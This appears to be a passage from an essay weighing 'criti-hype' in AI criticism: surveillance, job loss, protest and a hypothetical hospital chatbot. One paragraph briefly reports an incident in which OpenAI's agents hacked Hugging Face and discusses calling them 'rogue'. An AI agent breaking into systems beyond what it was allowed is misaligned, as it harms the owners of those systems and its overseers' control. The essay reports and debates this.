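Sharma's definition of impossible AI covers only tasks that no system can do. Better engineers might have fixed MIDAS, so testing before release would be a reasonable rule for fraud software, but testing can't make a tool do an impossible task. The 283 cases don't measure how often AI fails, because the researchers selected them for failing.

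They also found that fears about losing control of AI assume that it works, as do fears about language models spreading misinformation. They called the fears about control "extremely premature". They published the paper in June 2022, months before ChatGPT, and those passages have aged much worse than the case studies. AI models can now break into a hardened computer network and out-argue champion debaters, so a critic in 2026 should find out whether a particular system works rather than assume either answer.

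Their list of failures has also reached people who worry about advanced AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces it. The report treats confusion about a system's abilities as a danger in itself, since people may rely on a product for things it can't do, and adds that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of this danger.

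### Surveillance that works

Face recognition is a different case, because police already use it to find people. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, counted at least 454 people whom police detained after protests in 2021 rather than at them. Of these detentions, 363 followed a single rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The group attributes the increase in these later detentions to social media monitoring and face recognition.

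Police then began stopping people before they had protested. OVD-Info counted 141 such detentions in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the Moscow metro. Officers had indicated to 28 of them that biometrics had identified them.

These figures are good evidence that a government can use face recognition to pick out its opponents, which is what OpenGlobalRights feared from emotion recognition. They don't measure accuracy, because they leave out everyone the cameras missed and don't show how many people police stopped by mistake. But a critic who warns about this use of face recognition is describing what police have done, so the charge of criti-hype doesn't apply.

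Face recognition results vary widely between places. Raji and her colleagues mention a trial by New York's transit authority in which the reported error rate was 100 percent, though the authority continued with the programme. Critics therefore need to know which cameras, photographs and software they are discussing.

Face recognition is easier to check than emotion recognition because a face belongs to a particular person. Someone wrongly matched to a thief may be able to prove he was elsewhere, but Marda and Jakubowska point out that a person whom a machine has labelled angry cannot disprove it.

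Even accurate face recognition can lead police to stop many innocent people. Suppose police scan 10,000 people at a march, five of whom are on a wanted list. The software finds all five and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, or about ten people. Police then stop about 15 people, two-thirds of whom are not on the list. A critic could accept the vendor's claim of 99.9 percent accuracy as true and still point out that most of the people flagged were innocent.

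Critics who object only to such errors will have less to criticise as the software improves. If it stopped only the five people on the list, these critics would have no objection, even if the five were wanted for criticising the president. To object to that, a critic has to accept that the software works and argue that the state shouldn't have such power. The advice to question whether a system works is therefore excellent for emotion recognition but incomplete for face recognition.

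### Replacing programmers and call-centre workers

Employers are the main audience for the claim that AI can replace workers. Doctorow discusses their motives in *Bragging about replacing coders with AI is a sales-pitch*, an August 2025 post on his blog, Pluralistic. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and he thinks they can earn it back only if the companies that buy AI spend less on wages. Those companies could do so by replacing workers with AI or by using it to frighten them into accepting lower pay.

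Doctorow thinks technology companies advertise their products by boasting about their own layoffs. During the pandemic lockdowns they boasted about hiring, because investors then wanted growth. He accepts that technology job listings fell by 36 percent after ChatGPT appeared, but says that listings of nearly every kind fell too. He adds that technology companies mostly cut back on hiring marketers, administrative assistants and human resources staff, rather than programmers.

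In this post he doesn't accuse critics of repeating the boast, though in 2021 he accused AI scientists who predicted mass unemployment of overpromising. His argument still suggests how critics could hurt the people they want to help. If a union organiser tells programmers that AI is about to replace them, some may decide not to ask for a raise this year. Their employer gains from that fear whether or not the software can do their jobs.

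Evidence from 2026 supports part of the boast. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output using AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share the firm later reversed didn't rise. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

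Neither result shows how many programmers lost their jobs. A firm whose programmers produce twice as much code can dismiss half of them, or keep them all and build more. The gap between code and releases also suggests that writing code is only part of the work of turning an idea into a finished product. AI can already do a great deal of a programmer's work, but critics who say it is about to replace most programmers need more evidence than these two results.

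Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, cite a count of more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026 for which employers gave AI as a reason. The stated reason may not be the real one, since an employer that has hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to say it is modernising, which is the kind of performance Doctorow describes. Such an announcement may not impress investors. Luccioni and LaCroix also cite a study in which 56 percent of companies that announced job cuts saw their shares fall over the following months, though that is close to what chance would produce.

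They are less careful with evidence that AI's benefits are doubtful. They cite an experiment in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster but took 19 percent longer with them. The experiment tested tools from early 2025, so by November 2026 it was weak evidence about what programmers could do with current tools.

The decline is easier to see in call centres. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

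The industry association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the *Straits Times* article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

Critics can use these figures to argue for retraining or wage insurance for call-centre workers. If they instead say that AI has abolished the occupation, they repeat a vendor's advertisement and draw attention to a jobless future that may not come, rather than to former agents who now earn less working in shops.

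### Protest against "AI"

A headline about jobs lost to "AI" could refer to a chatbot, a scheduling program or job cuts that an employer wrongly blames on AI. Luccioni and LaCroix think this vagueness helps the industry. People use the word for statistical methods, finished products, data centres and imagined superintelligent machines, which have little in common. Someone who protests against "AI" may therefore seem to be fighting a single powerful being with a will of its own, much as the companies describe it. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that such protest supports the companies' exaggerations and obscures who decides what to build and where to use it.

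In their best example, technology executives defend building more data centres by saying that AI will help solve climate change. But according to Luccioni and LaCroix, the programs most useful for climate modelling or monitoring wildlife are mostly small predictive ones. The data centres mainly serve large language models, which use far more energy and have shown little value for such work. Calling both kinds of program "AI" lets executives claim the benefits of the small ones for the large ones, and protesters who denounce all of it as "AI" make this easier.

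These critics apply the same reasoning to the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like the unpredictable behaviour of a machine, and they would rather treat it as a matter of product safety and corporate responsibility. But the agents' behaviour and the company's negligence can both be real. Even if the company is responsible for what its agents did, people still need to know that the agents can behave this way.

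This complaint differs from Vinsel's, because a protester can use a vague word without making any claim about what a machine can do. In one of their examples, somebody paints "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the wall of an AI institute in Montreal, without saying that AI is clever. Posters of killer robots come closer to criti-hype than posters about the water that chatbots use, which don't imply that chatbots have any special power.

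Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure whether protest helps AI companies, and some of their evidence suggests it doesn't. They report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, among others, have temporarily halted data centre construction as they deal with opposition from residents and strain on local resources. These halts don't obviously help an industry that needs more data centres. Residents who oppose a data centre don't need a precise definition of AI, since they object to a particular building and its demand for electricity.

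They also go too far in claiming that laws intended to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. A law can use the word in its title and still contain precise rules, such as the European ban on emotion recognition at work. They themselves recommend laws about particular uses, such as a British one on models that generate images of child sexual abuse. Their advice to name the tool would improve most of the claims that AI-ethics critics make about surveillance and jobs.

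### Does the charge apply equally?

People who warn of extinction can fairly accuse their critics of criti-hype too. Vinsel coined the word to criticize academics and journalists, and Raji and her colleagues found the same fault in writing on AI ethics and policy. Some surveillance claims also fit the definition better than the extinction argument, which is older than the AI industry. Sharma describes an Israeli company, Faception, that says it can tell from a photograph whether somebody is a terrorist and calls its method "objective like blood testing". A critic who warns that Faception will expose every secret radical is repeating the company's own claim almost exactly.

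The best reply is that many AI-ethics critics contradict the vendors. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, for example, dismiss much of the industry's talk in *The AI Con*, and Marda and Jakubowska deny that emotion recognition can work at all. People can also object to Brian Russell's bankruptcy without believing that MIDAS was powerful. This defence doesn't apply to warnings of extinction, because they depend on AI systems being very capable.

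This reply works only for claims that a technology fails, or that it does harm whether or not it works. A critic who has exposed one useless product can still exaggerate what another can do, and her scepticism about the first isn't evidence about the second. The table applies the criti-hype charge to individual claims, on the assumption that each critic got her idea of the technology's abilities from its promoters.

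| Critic's claim | Must the tool work as advertised? | Evidence | Is it criti-hype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition will reveal every dissident in a crowd | Yes | Research contradicts it | Yes |
| Emotion recognition will cost good applicants jobs | No | Its readings are unreliable, and employers may trust them | No |
| Face recognition helps police track down protesters | Yes, at least often | Reports of detentions in Russia support it | No |
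| Face recognition leads to wrongful arrests | No | Police arrested Robert Williams after a false match | No |
| AI will soon replace most programmers | Yes | Output has risen, but the studies don't count jobs | Yes, if she states it as fact |
| Employers blame AI for job cuts | No | A count of announcements supports it | No |

The same critic could make all six claims in one article. Without the two that are criti-hype, the article would still give readers good reasons to oppose emotion recognition in hiring, restrict police use of face recognition, and ask employers which AI tool replaced the people they dismissed.

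## Whether exaggeration is the right thing to attack

Some of AI's fiercest opponents think that a critic who avoids criti-hype may still be wasting her time. They argue that debating what a product can do means debating a question its makers chose, and that AI would do most of its damage even if every advertisement for it were accurate.

### If all the hype vanished

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer predict that if all the hype around AI disappeared, "hardly any problem would be solved". They see AI as a series of political projects, and think the people behind those projects would carry on without the exaggeration.

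One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to search social media for foreigners whose visas it could cancel. A sceptic could call the software overhyped because it will certainly flag some people by mistake, but Blix and Glimmer think the officials want more deportations and less protest, and that mistakes help with both. If nobody can tell whom the software will pick next, everyone has a reason to keep quiet. They also describe how immigration agents came for Mahmoud Khalil over a cancelled student visa, learned that he was a permanent resident, and arrested him anyway. They don't say that AI had picked him out, but his case shows that correcting officials achieves little when they don't care whether they are right.

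Still, anyone who wants to help these students needs to know what the software can do. If it reliably finds people who criticise American foreign policy, a student can protect herself by staying silent, though she shouldn't have to. If it flags people more or less at random, silence won't protect her, and her lawyer can use its errors to challenge the decision.

Like Doctorow, Blix and Glimmer think that talk of replacing workers can hold down pay. They say the threat works even if the AI does the job badly, because employers often accept lower quality at a much lower price, as shoppers do with fast fashion.

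Suppose a translator's work is worth $60,000 a year to her employer, who pays her $50,000 and keeps $10,000. Translation software would produce work worth only $20,000, but it would cost $5,000, so the employer would keep $15,000. To keep her job, the translator would have to accept a pay cut to $45,000, even though the software is much worse than she is. A critic who told her the software was overhyped would be right but wouldn't help her.

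If the software's work were worth only $12,000, however, the employer would keep just $7,000 by using it. His threat would be a bluff, and she could safely refuse the pay cut if she knew how bad the software was. Blix and Glimmer are right that software doesn't have to match a person to threaten her wages, but she still needs to know how good it is to decide whether to accept the cut.

They accept that correcting false claims is important, and object only to making it the centre of AI criticism. They make their own claim about AI's capabilities when they predict cheap, mediocre substitutes for workers and "not full automation". A union that relied on this forecast would be poorly prepared if AI came to do the work better than its members.

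### Entrenchment

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026), a related critique by three University of Michigan researchers, argues that hype is a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it entrenches the industry. Entrenchment here means that power and resources collect in a few companies, AI spreads quickly into many sectors, and the public loses its say over where the technology is going.

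People who think the trouble with hype is inaccuracy usually recommend AI literacy, which means teaching the public how the technology works and what it can do. Chowdhary and colleagues instead recommend contestation, in which critics undermine the legitimacy of the people who promote AI and build enough collective power to pursue other plans for it.

They are right that accurate information isn't enough. If a company's medical chatbot is excellent, every hospital in a country may come to depend on that company. Patients can reasonably object to that dependence even if they accept everything the company says about the chatbot, and learning how language models work wouldn't give them a say in the matter.

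But hype entrenches the industry largely because people believe it. Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, cites a consultancy's forecast that AI will add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the economy. Politicians may treat such a number as objective evidence and use it to justify large commitments in national budgets. If the number has no sound basis, saying so weakens the case for the spending. LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026) summarises an argument by three scholars that exaggeration itself leaves less room for democratic control of AI. If they are right, exaggeration helps entrench the industry, and correcting it is one way to resist.

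People who challenge an institution's use of AI also need facts. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of these disputes, found that institutions often begin by denying the harm or obscuring who is responsible. Challengers therefore have to document what the system did and who was involved. The study also supports part of Green's argument, because challengers who stick to technical debate risk arguing on the institution's terms. Even when challengers win, institutions often delay the changes they promised or make only some of them.

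Literacy and contestation are less opposed than Green and his colleagues suggest. In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) want to teach people to resist AI and help govern it, as well as use it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who have spent years exposing hype, end their book with strategies for resistance and refusal, according to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Beyond Impact Lingo* recommends demanding evidence for companies' promises, and points to local campaigns against data centres as a way to expose the downsides of those promises.

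Green's advice suits those campaigns especially well. In Hindi (2026), in *Green*, he says that anyone who doubts the opposition is real should go to a town hall meeting. Residents can oppose a data centre without knowing whether the chatbots inside it are any good, but a patient whose doctor is consulting a chatbot can't ignore that question so easily.

### A way to dismiss warnings

People can also use the word "criti-hype" to avoid thinking about a warning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay in February 2023. LeCun (2023) defined criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Vinsel's own definition doesn't include the word "imagined". Under LeCun's, anyone who calls a warning criti-hype has already decided that the danger isn't real, and may see no need to read the warning. This definition was convenient for LeCun because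 Meta was building the technology.

Complaints about hype can become automatic too. In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, Bachman writes that he hears calls to resist AI hype much more often than he hears the hype. His college colleagues kept explaining why AI wouldn't take their jobs, though he hadn't heard any administrator say it would. This is his impression of one college, and he accepts that people in business are under more pressure.

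Luccioni and LaCroix have a better reason to distrust alarm. Like Vallor, they argue that it strengthens industry insiders, and add that it makes decisions about energy or working conditions look like engineering problems. That is a reason to let more people take part in those decisions. But a hospital that learns of a dangerous fault in its chatbot should still fix it, even if the warning makes the vendor's engineers more important.

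### Underrating AI to avoid flattering it

Fear of committing criti-hype can also lead critics to describe a technology as weaker than it is. Cory Doctorow wrote his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, to make people better critics of AI. In the Salon interview *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he warns them not to treat AI as uniquely immoral, because he thinks this makes it sound like "an extraordinary technology", which is what its promoters want investors to believe. He imagines the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking Gulf states for money and quoting their critics as proof that they are about to "make God".

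Doctorow's alternative is to call AI a normal technology. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026), he says that without the investment bubble, people would call these sometimes useful tools "plug-ins".

Doctorow told Salon that the grander view of AI was both wrong and "tactically foolish". These are different objections, since a description that helps Sam Altman raise money may still be true. A critic who chooses the duller description for tactical reasons is still choosing what to say about the technology in response to the companies' sales pitch, much as Vinsel's targets did.

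Some of Doctorow's own descriptions already understate what AI can do. He writes that the only jobs AI can do better than people "are jobs that shouldn't exist", such as working out how to steal wages without getting caught. But finding serious software flaws is a job that should exist, and five weeks before he posted this, Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview was finding ones that people had missed. He also writes, in a passage from the book quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), that AI's inventors "haven't even invented a tool that can do your job for you". That is still true for most readers, but by November an AI agent could match a professional on about two freelance projects in five, and people who do such work need to know that.

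In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler says he believes that critics like Doctorow care about people but give them harmful advice. He compares it to telling people in the 1980s that computers were a passing fad, so they needn't learn to use them. This is a little unfair to Doctorow, who expects useful AI models to survive the bubble. But a nurse who hears that chatbots are only plug-ins may not bother to learn where they fail.

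Critics may also feel social pressure to underrate AI. The journalist Kevin Roose has complained of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously", as Read reports in *The AI backlash backlash*. Another journalist, Casey Newton, thinks critics who say "AI is fake and sucks" keep the public from seeing real threats. Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, calls Newton's argument reductive, and it does fit some critics less well than others. Bender and Hanna, for example, also write about harms AI has already done.

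In *VET*, Morris (2026) separates these judgments by classifying statements about AI according to valence, effectiveness and trajectory, or roughly whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is going. She lists "AI Denial" among the narratives that deserve criticism, along with hype and doom. A critic who uses her categories can say that a product works very well but that a hospital still shouldn't buy it.

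### A hospital buys a chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a chatbot that asks emergency patients about their symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. The vendor says it is as accurate as the hospital's doctors, and the managers hope to employ fewer of them. Vinsel, Doctorow and Green would each tell a critic to focus on something different.

In his 2024 essay "Start Where the Pain Is", Vinsel complained that researchers who say they care about suffering keep choosing to study "barely existing" technologies. According to Selwyn, Vinsel wants them to begin with hardships that scholars already know about, such as unsafe housing or lack of medicine, and only then ask what part technology plays. His model is Julia Ticona's research on people in insecure jobs. She started with the people themselves, meeting them in phone shops and petrol stations and learning how they used their phones to get by.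 They had digital access, and much of their trouble came from depending on it in a system designed to profit from inequality.

At the hospital, a critic who followed this advice might find that patients wait nine hours, can't get an interpreter and go home with prescriptions they can't afford. She might also find that nurses lose half their shift to an old records system that no journalist has written about. These may be worse problems than the chatbot. She might conclude that the hospital should buy the chatbot if it would shorten the wait.

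A researcher could easily miss the harm a hospital's planned chatbot would do, because it hasn't hurt anyone yet. Even after the hospital installs it, a patient may not know that his diagnosis was wrong, so he won't mention it in an interview. How common a technology seems also depends on where the researcher looks. Selwyn gives face recognition as an example of an emerging threat that attracts critics before they have checked how widespread it is, but Russian police were probably already using it to find protesters in 2021.

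Doctorow thinks critics should look at how AI companies are financed. In his view, technology companies need a story about growth, because investors value a company's shares far less once it stops growing. AI companies have promised to replace workers. Willison (2025) quotes a speech in which Doctorow says that the boss fires you, keeps half your salary and gives the other half to the AI company. Doctorow told Salon that executives find the idea of "a hospital without doctors" so attractive that a salesman can persuade them to buy AI that can't do the work. He therefore tells critics to switch "from fighting technologies to fighting bosses", a line from the book that *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (Pennisi, 2026) quotes.

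The "reverse centaur" in his title is a worker who serves a machine, while a centaur is a worker helped by one. Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* illustrates the difference with radiologists. AI can help them notice tumours they might have missed, or a hospital can fire nine out of ten and leave the last one to check the AI's work and take the blame for its errors.

A critic who followed Doctorow would ask how many doctors the hospital plans to keep. Suppose ten doctors each see 24 patients in an eight-hour shift, or one every 20 minutes. If the hospital keeps one doctor to approve the chatbot's 240 diagnoses, she has two minutes for each. The critic would also ask what happens if the vendor goes bankrupt after the other nine have retrained or retired. Both are good questions, and the critic can ask them without knowing how the chatbot works.

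But she can't judge the investment without knowing how well the chatbot works. If it could safely do most of the doctors' work, the savings would be real and the investors might get their money back. The introduction to Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* calls worrying about whether AI can do your job "a blind alley", then describes a bubble built on systems that can't do what their salesmen promise. Doctorow's case against the investment therefore depends on whether AI can do the job, which he tells critics not to worry about.

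The financial argument would also leave out patients who need the chatbot. A rural clinic with no doctor saves no wages by using a chatbot, but it might save lives. It is also hard to predict when a bubble will burst. Doctorow said that investment had doubled to $1.4 trillion in the year since he wrote the book, and Widder and Hicks's *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* had described the bubble as deflating even before that. A hospital that waits for the collapse may wait for years. Blix and Glimmer object to the whole approach because they see no use in warning investors about bad investments. They overlook the pension savers among those investors and the patients who would lose their doctors if the vendor failed.

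Green would have critics organise with their colleagues at work. His own university, Michigan, has an example of how this might begin. *Resisting AI Solutionism through Workplace Collective Action* (2025) describes how librarians, academics, other staff and students there formed a coalition in autumn 2024 and held a public workshop to question whether AI was inevitable at the university. Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, reports on a conference where many teachers hated AI and others thought it could help with tedious parts of the job, but they agreed that management should never make it compulsory. National Nurses United, an American union, has published its own "A.I. justice" principles.

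At the hospital, nurses, doctors and patients could demand a say before the managers sign a contract for the chatbot. They could ask for the right to overrule it without punishment, a minimum number of doctors on each shift and a way to end the contract. If they won these terms, they would then have to check that the managers kept to them. A critic can't do any of this alone, even by writing a devastating article about the chatbot's accuracy.

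A campaign can also achieve the wrong outcome, because a union may be strong enough to win demands that are mistaken. Doctors have jobs to protect, and a coalition with the power to stop a bad chatbot could also use it against a good one. Future patients, who have the most to gain or lose, won't take part in the decision.

The hospital would still need someone to check whether the chatbot's diagnoses are correct, whichever of these three critics it followed. A post from 4S, a society for social studies of science, accepts that hype is here to stay but says that regulating safety-critical equipment requires precision. Sharma's advice to attack a product's validity and Phillips's demand that people examine the evidence are most useful here.

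### Studying harms before they arrive

Harms that have no victims yet are the hardest problem for Vinsel's advice. Selwyn briefly admits that researchers might prevent some harms by watching for new threats, but he doubts that criticism of exam-monitoring software is why most universities don't use it. There is a better case for early research than the one he gives.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. A researcher who waits until she can measure the harm will usually be too late to change much. Once the hospital has dismissed its doctors and rebuilt its emergency department around the chatbot, even clear evidence of harm may not persuade it to go back.

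Some harms are irreversible. A patient who dies of an undiagnosed heart attack can't benefit from a later study, and human extinction would leave nobody to carry one out. For this reason, governments make drug companies test new medicines before selling them. Few people would prefer to wait for patients to report side effects.

Early research still wastes money if most technologies never arrive. Suppose each study costs $200,000 and one new technology in ten becomes common. A funder then spends $2 million for each study that proves useful, which is worthwhile if that study prevents $5 million of harm. If only one technology in a hundred becomes common, the funder spends $20 million to prevent the same harm. Researchers planning this work therefore need an honest estimate of whether a technology will succeed, which they won't get by copying its promoters' forecasts.

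Critics can also study what will happen if the promoters fail. Hong describes an American woman who regained partial vision with a bionic implant, then lost it again when the company that developed the implant went bankrupt. Before surgeons implanted the first device, somebody could have asked who would maintain it if the company closed. That question concerns a future harm but doesn't require believing the company's boasts.

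The hospital could do its own early research by running the chatbot for three months without showing its suggestions to anyone who treats patients. Doctors would diagnose patients as usual, and researchers would later find out what had been wrong with each patient and compare the doctors' diagnoses with the chatbot's suggestions. If the chatbot missed a dangerous condition in one patient in 500, a trial with 3,000 patients would probably reveal about six such mistakes, and none of those patients' care would have depended on the chatbot.
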